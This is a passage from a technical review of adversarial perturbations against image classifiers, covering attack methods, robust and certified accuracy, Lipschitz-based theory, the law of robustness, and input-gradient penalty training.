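# Smooth predictions and human-aligned features as defences against small image perturbations

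## Small perturbations, robust accuracy and two ideas for defence

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can make it misclassify a picture by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Two ideas lie behind many of the defences they have proposed since 2013. One is to make the network's output change little when its input changes little. The other is to make the network rely on the kind of stable features that people use to recognise objects.

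### The attack as a mathematical problem

An image classifier is a function *f* that takes a picture as a list of numbers *x* and gives each class a score. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so *x* contains 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, but experimenters usually use a subset with a thousand classes.

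Training adjusts the function's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct class *y* gets a high score. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and differentiate the same loss with respect to the pixel values. The resulting input gradient gives the direction to nudge each of the 3,072 values to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise.

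By convention, a perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. A norm measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10 the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in an image can change at once, each in its own direction. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this is only 2.3 levels per value, but the attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

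These budgets are meant to approximate changes too small to matter to a person. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) take the budgets in *RobustBench* from earlier work, which set them so that the correct label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. They add that resisting such changes is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, since a small rotation or colour shift can exceed the budget and still leave the object obvious.

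The attack is then a constrained maximisation problem. Among all changes δ of size at most ε, the attacker looks for the one that maximises the loss of *f*(*x* + δ) on the correct class *y*. No known fast method is guaranteed to find this maximum for a large network, so every practical attack is an approximation.

### How attackers approach the maximum

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep networks by looking for the smallest change, in L2 norm, that makes the network output a chosen wrong class. They found one that was hard to see for every image they tried on every network they studied. One network, trained on MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, misclassified 1.54% of test digits. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make it misclassify every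 digit in its own training set, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. The perturbations also affected other networks. When the researchers enlarged some of them to size 0.1 and tested them on a second network, trained on a separate set of digit images, it erred 43% of the time, against 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

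Szegedy and colleagues described the networks' behaviour as "fairly discontinuous" and pictured adversarial images as rare pockets among ordinary ones. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the reverse in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·*m*·*n*, where *n* is the number of values and *m* the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, ε·*n* is about 96. The attack therefore shifts the score as much as moving 96 pixel values of average weight across their full range, although no single value has moved by more than eight levels. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its changes mostly cancel, and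 if all the weights were of equal size, random signs would typically shift the score about 55 times less.

Linear classifiers do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they perturbed each pixel by 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable to people. The argument is only approximate for neural networks, but it led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. It takes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction. If the loss were exactly linear across the budget, no L-infinity attack could do better.

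It is not exactly linear, so an attacker can gain by taking several smaller steps. In projected gradient descent, the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step and moves any pixel value that falls outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tests both methods on a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed at each step to raise the current model's loss. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) lists adversarial training as still among the most widely used defences. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven projected steps and 45.8% after twenty, so testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by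 about ten percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no gradient-based attack would find much more damaging perturbations, but conceded that isolated ones might exist.

The conjecture can fail badly on other networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to two choices that attackers had been making by hand: a fixed step size, which often leaves the search stuck, and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and the attack stalls. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead to adversarial perturbations although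 these still exist. Multiplying every score by the same very large positive constant is enough to cause it, without changing any predictions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, has become the standard battery. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- projected gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that halves whenever progress slows;
- the same procedure on a different loss, a ratio of score differences that rescaling cannot affect;
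- FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores and no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks can make a large difference. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), the cross-entropy attack alone left 79.67% of test images correctly classified, while all four together left 40.22%. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from published defences, and for all but one they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. On a network from Mądry and colleagues' work, AutoAttack still left 44.04% of images correctly classified, not far below the twenty-step figure, so their conjecture held up fairly well in the setting where they had made it.

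*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind, though Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Figures from different papers are not always exactly comparable. For instance, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the public leaderboard.

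### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general; Croce and colleagues point out that for the usual budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on it.

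Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried. A successful attack proves that an image can be misclassified, because it produces a perturbation that anyone can check, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of images that would still be classified correctly under any allowed perturbation.

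Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. If a proof attempt fails, the image may still be safe, because proof methods rely on approximations that overestimate how much a perturbation could change the scores. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

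RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues founded, includes a network for which the two bounds almost meet. At a budget of 8/255, its developers proved 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images safe, and the network still classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, which leaves 40 of the 10,000 images in doubt. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the leaderboard gives no certified figure for most entries. An upper bound from AutoAttack alone can be too high. The network in second place in April 2026 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% once attackers had adapted their method to its defence.

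On the same leaderboard, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Changing each colour value by at most eight levels is enough to make it misclassify practically every image it had classified correctly. The entry in first place in April 2026 reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. For about a fifth of all test images, its answer was still correct only until the image was perturbed. The leaderboard admits only deterministic networks with usable gradients, because standard attacks can give misleading results on other networks.

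### Two ideas for defence

The call for smooth predictions dates from the discovery of adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues observed that many machine-learning methods assume that very similar inputs belong to the same class, and that neural networks violate this assumption even though it is sound for images. They proposed calculating a bound on how much each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input, and penalising large bounds during training. They noted that small enough bounds would rule out adversarial perturbations, but that large bounds do not show that any exist. "Smooth" here means that the output changes little for any perturbation within the budget. A steep straight line has no kinks or jumps, but it is not smooth in this sense. The linear explanation and the complaint about discontinuity are therefore less opposed than they sound, because in both, a small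 change to the input changes the output too much.

The second idea is to have the network rely on the patterns people use to recognise things. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers which do well on ordinary test images "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the label. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the class, including faint regularities in the pixels that mean nothing to a person. If an attacker can reverse such a pattern within the budget, a network that depends on it will fail. A network that recognised a cat the way people do would be harder to fool, since changes within the budget hardly affect the patterns people use.

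There is some reason to expect smooth predictions and human-aligned features to go together. People classify pictures well and are hardly affected by perturbations of this size, so whatever they rely on must be fairly stable. A network that is accurate and equally stable must also rely on stable patterns, and the ones people use are obvious candidates. But the inference is loose. A network that gives every picture the same scores is perfectly stable and has learned nothing, so stability can matter only together with accuracy. Even an accurate and stable network might depend on regularities that people ignore. Conversely, a network might identify a cat by its outline, as a person would, and still compute the outline in a way that lets thousands of tiny pixel changes add up.

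No single kind of evidence can settle whether smoothness and human-like features are one property or two. Studies with human observers are the only direct way to find out whether people and networks use the same patterns, but a match does not by itself show that those patterns caused the robustness. Experiments with manipulated datasets come closer to identifying causes. Experimenters remove or relabel certain patterns, train an ordinary network on the resulting data, and test whether its vulnerability depends on those patterns. Training experiments can show that a method raises robust accuracy, but a method that makes a network smoother may also change the features it relies on, so the score is not enough to determine which change was responsible. Independent attacks can refute a claim of robustness but cannot establish one. A proof can establish robustness for a single image, but only within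 a given perturbation budget. Theory can establish results for every image from stated assumptions about the network and the data, such as a limit on how fast the scores can change, but measurements are needed to check whether real networks and photographs satisfy those assumptions.

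## What theory says about smooth predictions and robust features

Linear classifiers are a natural starting point because both defences act on the weights and the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

### The linear case

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score *w*·*x*, the sum of every pixel value times its weight. A perturbation δ changes the score by *w*·δ. Under an L-infinity budget ε, pixel value *i* can add at most ε|*wᵢ*| to this change. As in the linear argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker can reach all these maxima at once, so the largest possible change is ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*wₙ*|).

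A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. If each has a weight of size 0.01 and the perturbation budget ε is 8/255, the absolute weights add up to 30.72 and the score can change by at most 0.96. With random signs, the typical change is only 0.01·ε·√3,072, or about 0.017. A picture with a score of 0.5 in favour of the correct class would therefore still be classified correctly under practically any random pattern of this size, but misclassified under the worst-case pattern. With the same weights on a picture twice as wide and twice as high, the worst change would rise to 3.86, while the typical random change would only double, to 0.035.

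A linear classifier can resist such attacks only if the sum of its absolute weights is small compared with its scores. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that adversarial training of a linear classifier amounts to ordinary training after subtracting ε times that sum from every example's score for its correct class. Each unit of weight on an input therefore lowers this score by ε and raises it, on average, by the input's correlation with the label. Roughly, an input is worth using only if its correlation exceeds the budget ε.

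They saw this pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and with few enough pixels the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. For linear models, then, limiting sensitivity and selecting robust features lead to much the same classifier. But the features need not be human-like, because a pixel counts as robust if its correlation with the label exceeds the budget, whether or not people would look at it.

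### The margin bound

A weaker statement holds for every classifier, linear or not. Let *g*(*x*) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class, and suppose that *g* is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of length ‖δ‖ moves it by at most *K*‖δ‖. Then

*g*(*x* + δ) ≥ *g*(*x*) − *K*‖δ‖,

and the other class cannot overtake as long as the right-hand side is positive. The runner-up has the least ground to make up, and its gap is the margin. If all the score differences are *K*-Lipschitz, no change shorter than margin/*K* alters the prediction. With a margin of 1 and *K* = 2, for example, a picture is safe against every change shorter than 0.5.

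This is the main mathematical argument for smooth predictions, and it needs no assumption about the data. But *K* is hard to find. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the L2 Lipschitz constant of a differentiable score is the length of its gradient at the steepest point anywhere in its domain. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound, but often a very loose one. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no actual change is doubled ten times. Some designers therefore build networks to a fixed Lipschitz bound from the start.

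A small *K* means little without the margin. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, note that rescaling all the scores changes no predictions. Dividing the scores by 100 divides both *K* and the margin by 100, so the safe distance stays the same. Measurements on trained networks also show that smoothness does not determine robustness by itself. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, estimated how steeply the outputs of several CIFAR-10 networks changed within the budget around test images. The average steepness was 425.7 for an ordinary network, 28.5 for one trained with a penalty on its input gradients, and 26.2 for an adversarially trained one. Under a ten-step attack, the gradient-penalised network classified 21.3% of test images correctly and the adversarially trained one 43.5%. Smaller margins in the gradient-penalised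 network could explain the difference, though the averages may also hide steep spots around many images.

The safe distance also depends on the norm. Changing all 3,072 values by the full L-infinity budget of 8/255, as the fast gradient sign method does, gives a change with an L2 length of (8/255)·√3,072, or about 1.74. A proof that no L2 change of up to 1.4 alters the prediction therefore guarantees safety only up to about 6.4 levels per value, not eight. A proof for the L-infinity budget of 8/255 likewise covers all L2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value.

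### Why a small gradient is not enough

The margin bound depends on the steepest slope that an attacker can reach. It is much easier to compute the slope at the image itself, and a natural shortcut is to train the network to make that slope small. A second-order expansion of the loss ℓ shows how this can go wrong. For a small change *r*,

ℓ(*x* + *r*) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + *g*·*r* + ½ *r*·*Hr*,

where *g* now stands for the input gradient of the loss and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Its largest eigenvalue, ν, is the strongest upward curvature in any direction.

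Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this expansion to bound the shortest L2 perturbation that fools a two-class network. Suppose that the loss has to rise by *c* before the network errs. If the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature, a step of length *s* along it raises the loss by ‖*g*‖*s* + ½ν*s*², and setting this equal to *c* gives

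*s* = (‖*g*‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2ν*c*/‖*g*‖²) − 1).

Let *c* be 0.5 and the gradient have length 0.1. If the loss has no curvature, the attacker must move a distance of 5. If the curvature is 100, a distance of 0.099 is enough. Removing the gradient would barely help, because the curvature alone would raise the loss by 0.5 within a distance of 0.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness for this reason. Small gradients can also cause gradient masking, so the defence may look successful under test.

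The formula is exact only for the quadratic approximation, but the measurements suggest that curvature matters in real networks. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and the direction of strongest curvature was 0.43, where 1 is perfect alignment and random directions give about 0.02. After further training on adversarial images, the alignment rose to 0.90 and the curvature fell sharply. With a budget of 4/255, a one-step attack left the original network 38.0% accurate and a twenty-step attack left it 0.2% accurate. The retrained network was 61.0% accurate under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the twenty-step attack. The extra steps helped the attack much more against the original network, which suggests that its gradient at the image is a poor guide to the whole neighbourhood.

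These results complicate the linear explanation of adversarial perturbations. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for counting the linear pieces along a line. The line from an image in the direction of the fast gradient sign method crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, and it does refute the claim that an image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece. But small changes can add up over thousands of inputs without exact linearity, and the number of pieces does not show how much the slope changes between them. A defender wants a nearly linear loss, provided that its slope is small.

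### One reliable feature and many weak ones

None of this shows that a smooth classifier can also be accurate. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple model of data in which a smooth classifier cannot be fully accurate. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. There are also *d* weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

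With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. The weak features are non-robust, however, because an attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06*y* from every one, which makes them look exactly as if they came from the opposite class. The reliable feature is robust because its values are +1 and −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it.

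Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*) when the attacker's budget is at least 2η. Let *a* be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose reliable feature is right, and *b* its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Its clean error is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is at most δ. If the attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose reliable feature is right, the attacked example is indistinguishable from a clean example of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier is correct on the attacked example only if it would misclassify that clean example, which happens with probability *b*. By the same reasoning, it classifies attacked examples whose reliable feature is wrong correctly with probability *a*. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore *pb* + (1 −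 *p*)*a*. Since *p* is at least one half, this accuracy is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times the clean error.

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only the robust feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data would not remove the trade-off, because the proof holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the weak features no weight, which produces the 95% solution. As in the linear case above, the same change makes the classifier less sensitive and makes it rely on the robust feature.

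The model is far simpler than photographs. Its weak features are independent once the label is known and follow unbounded normal distributions, while in photographs neighbouring pixels vary together and pixel values are bounded. The theorem also assumes a perturbation budget large enough to reverse every weak feature completely. It establishes that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but whether they do for images depends on whether photographs contain many predictive patterns that small changes can reverse.

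### How far apart the classes lie

Yang and colleagues argue that the conflict is not inherent in image classification. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation budget was 0.031, and 0.737 on MNIST, where the budget was 0.1. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were similar. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three of the 73,257 examples. A selection of ImageNet classes also needed cleaning because it contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

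If every pair of images from different classes is at least 2*r* apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists, and the proof constructs it. The classifier divides the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class by *r* and predicts the class with the smallest result. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by at most *r* changes each result by at most 1. For an image in the dataset, the result is 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class, so moving the image by less than *r* cannot change the prediction. This is the margin bound again, with a margin of 2 and score differences that are 2/*r*-Lipschitz. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be about 0.106, more than three times the budget.

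Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the Tsipras model are not separated, because its normal distributions overlap and its reliable feature is sometimes wrong. They conclude that the trade-off in neural networks comes from training methods and "is *not intrinsic*". They concede that the theorem covers all the images that a distribution can produce, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

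Separation in the L-infinity norm is a weak requirement, because two images are 0.212 apart as soon as one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 levels. Even samples from the Tsipras model would meet it. With 10,000 weak features, two examples of opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while separation for a budget of 0.06 requires only 0.12. A finite sample would therefore look very well separated, although no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the distribution that produced it. The measured distances show that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on the datasets themselves at the standard budgets, but they cannot rule out a trade-off on new images.

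Human vision is both accurate and robust, which is better evidence against such a trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks. Those models may score higher partly because they use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, training them to be robust would lower their accuracy, even where human-level robust accuracy is possible.

### The law of robustness

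Even if a classifier exists, a network of practical size may be unable to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on how smooth a model with few parameters can be if it fits noisy data. Their result applies to a model with *q* adjustable parameters and *n* training examples, each a vector of *d* numbers with a typical length of about 1. The labels are noisy, so even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ². A model whose training error is clearly below σ² has partly fitted the noise, and its L2 Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(*nd*/*q*), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the error is below σ².

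Fitting *n* examples takes about *n* parameters, but a model of that size must have a Lipschitz constant of order √*d*, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Keeping the constant from growing with *d* takes about *nd* parameters, or roughly 150 million for 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each.

The proof starts with a single fixed function. Under an assumption called isoperimetry, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs when *d* is large. The probability that it fits all *n* random labels of +1 and −1 is therefore at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²), where *L* is its Lipschitz constant. A model family with *q* bounded parameters behaves like a finite collection of about exp(*q*) functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(*q* − *nd*/*L*²), which is tiny unless *L*² is at least of order *nd*/*q*.

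The law is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a smooth bump of the right height at each training example. It fits every example with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters and has a constant Lipschitz bound. It is of little use as a classifier, though, because it memorises the examples and outputs zero far from all of them. A smooth fit therefore need not use any general features, let alone ones that a person would recognise.

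A large network is not automatically smooth. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites results by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. By their measure of sensitivity, the first kind, in which only the last layer is trained on top of random features, stays non-robust however many parameters it has. The second kind reaches the limit once it has about *nd* parameters.

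Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' robust training experiments on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The law gives one to ten million parameters if the digit images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150 rather than 784. One parameter per example would give only about 60,000. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had between 100 million and one billion. The law's estimates depend heavily on the guess for the effective dimension.

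### Extensions to classifiers and to new images

The original law uses squared error and a Lipschitz constant, and a classifier's Lipschitz constant has the rescaling problem. Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the average L2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. They show that if a classifier fits its training data better than any classifier in its family can fit the whole distribution, this average distance is at most of order √(*q*/(*nd*)), so it must be small unless *q* is about *nd*. For a finite family, *q* is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. For families with continuous parameters, they use the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, the same ratio as in the margin bound.

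They also trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of its training images. The average distance to a boundary grew with width and followed test accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 networks with only fully connected layers were about 50% accurate on test images, far below current models, and the researchers measured distances with attacks, which can only overestimate them. The average could also be high even if half of the images lay right next to a boundary.

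Smoothness on training images does not guarantee robustness on new ones either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum gap between robustness on training data and on new data for models that fit noise. If a perturbation can move the output by at most *t*, the squared error on perturbed training data is at most (√*e* + *t*)², where *e* is the error on the clean training data. On new data, the error cannot fall below the noise level σ². If σ² is 0.25, *e* is 0.04 and *t* is 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09, but the test error is at least 0.25.

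Yang and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in practice, although label noise is not necessarily the cause. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step attack on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. By the law of robustness, more data makes a smooth fit harder for a network of fixed size, but it also leaves fewer ways to fit the data that fail on new images.

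More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole family of smooth functions, the bound grows as *n*^(1/*d*), just as it does without perturbations. For functions with small error, the bound also depends on the size of the perturbation. Their results cover only squared error, and they report no experiments. For images at full pixel dimension, the bound for the whole family is practically uninformative, because with *n* = 50,000 and *d* = 3,072, *n*^(1/*d*) is about 1.004.

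### Assumptions that real images break

The factor *d* in the law comes from isoperimetry. This property holds for high-dimensional normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Nobody has established that photographs satisfy it, and von Berg and colleagues list this as an open question. When they made synthetic data less concentrated, stability grew less with network width. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and still obtains lower bounds for any norm, including L-infinity. According to Peter, however, its bound for networks with *q* parameters is only of order √(*n*/*q*), so about *n* parameters might be enough for a smooth fit.

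Peter's own results relax the conditions less drastically. One allows the parts of a mixture to differ in how concentrated they are, which suits images because some classes are more varied than others. Another covers models that output several scores. A third replaces isoperimetry with a weaker form of concentration at the same rate, but only for models that are small relative to their data. With his constants, the limit is below 16 parameters per training example, whereas a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 pictures would need about 3,072. He proves that some restriction of this kind is necessary, though it may not have to be this strict. His lower bounds also contain a factor of 1/512, so they cannot be used to predict the size of an actual network.

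The assumption of independent examples fails when a dataset contains duplicates, such as those Yang and colleagues found. The duplicate in SVHN even has conflicting labels, so two classes are at distance zero. Whether the assumption of noise holds is harder to judge, because benchmark labels are mostly correct. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the few per cent of MNIST digits that good models get wrong as noise. Without noise, a small network might fit the data both perfectly and smoothly, and the law would not apply. The law also does not apply if training stops before the model's error falls below the noise level, so a defender can avoid needing a very large network by not fitting the last few training examples.

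## Training experiments that penalise sensitivity at the training images

A direct way to make predictions smooth is to add the size of the input gradient to the quantity that training minimises. For a training image *x* with loss ℓ(*x*), the objective becomes

ℓ(*x*) + (λ/2)·‖∇ℓ(*x*)‖²,

where ∇ℓ(*x*) is the input gradient and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. With a very large λ, the network does best by giving every image the same scores. Unlike adversarial training, the method needs only unmodified images.

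### How the penalty approximates the worst case

Close to an image the loss is roughly linear, so the formula for linear classifiers applies with the input gradient in place of the weights. To first order, the worst-case loss is ℓ(*x*) + ε‖∇ℓ(*x*)‖, where the norm is the L1 norm (the sum of the gradient's absolute entries) for an L-infinity budget ε and the Euclidean length for an L2 budget. If the L1 norm is 30 and the L-infinity budget is 4/255, the attacker can add about 0.47 to the loss.

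This expression contains the norm, not its square. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, obtain the square by removing the fixed limit on how far the attacker can move. The attacker may move any distance *s*, but *s*²/(2τ) is subtracted from the resulting increase in loss. Moving in the worst direction then gains *s*‖∇ℓ‖ − *s*²/(2τ), which is largest at *s* = τ‖∇ℓ‖, where it equals τ‖∇ℓ‖²/2. This is the penalty above with λ = τ. If the loss also has curvature of up to *C*, a penalty on the slope can still bound the attacker's gain, but its weight must rise to τ/(1 − τ*C*), and the bound holds only while τ*C* is below 1.

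### One training step

1. A forward pass computes the scores and the loss ℓ(*x*).
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient.
3. The program squares the gradient's length, multiplies it by λ/2 and adds it to the loss.
4. It differentiates this total with respect to the network's weights.
5. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

The fourth step takes the most computation. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so differentiating it with respect to the weights requires second derivatives. The standard technique, double backpropagation, differentiates through the backward pass.

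Finlay and Oberman avoid this by estimating the slope from two values of the loss. They divide the gradient by its length to get a direction *d*, hold *d* fixed, and evaluate the loss again at *x* + *hd*, with *h* = 0.01. The penalty becomes ((ℓ(*x* + *hd*) − ℓ(*x*))/*h*)², which needs only ordinary derivatives. If the loss rises from 0.200 to 0.205 over this distance, the estimated slope is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. On networks for CIFAR-10, this method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. The estimate also includes some of the curvature between the two points, which is a useful error because training then lowers that curvature as well.

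Finlay and Oberman tested CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with four attacks, at least one of which used no gradients. The network with the stronger L1 penalty had a clean accuracy of 91.0%, and it classified 81.5% of images correctly at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 41.3% at 8/255. Networks adversarially trained for those budgets reached 83.2% and 54.0%. Finlay and Oberman put the gap in accuracy at about five percentage points, but by their figures it is 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 at 8/255, the usual budget. The penalised network took 5.2 hours to train, compared with 10.8 to 12.1 for the adversarially trained networks, and its clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of the network trained for 8/255.

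### Evidence from transferred attacks

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) applied the squared L2 penalty to small datasets of digits, letters and house numbers. Much of their evidence came from transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and tries it on another. The penalised networks resisted perturbations made for the other networks in the study, including adversarially trained ones. Perturbations made for the penalised networks also fooled the others. People rated the penalised networks' mistakes as more reasonable, and their input gradients were easier to read as explanations of a prediction.

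Transferred attacks are weak evidence of robustness, because when one fails, the two networks may only be vulnerable in different directions. An attacker who knows the defended network can use that network's gradients instead. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared both kinds of attack on an ImageNet network trained with a sensitivity penalty. The network classified 63.59% of images correctly under a 100-step attack transferred from an adversarially trained network, 54% when the same attack used the penalised network's own gradients, and 51.58% under AutoAttack, twelve percentage points below the transferred result.

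### Penalising all the class scores

A network can lower a penalty on the input gradient of the loss by becoming very confident in the correct class, without making its scores less steep. For cross-entropy, this gradient is the sum of (*pₖ* − *yₖ*)∇*zₖ* over all classes, where *zₖ* is the score of class *k*, *pₖ* is its probability, and *yₖ* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the correct class has a probability of 0.999, none of the factors (*pₖ* − *yₖ*) is larger than 0.001 in size, so the penalty almost vanishes even if the scores are steep.

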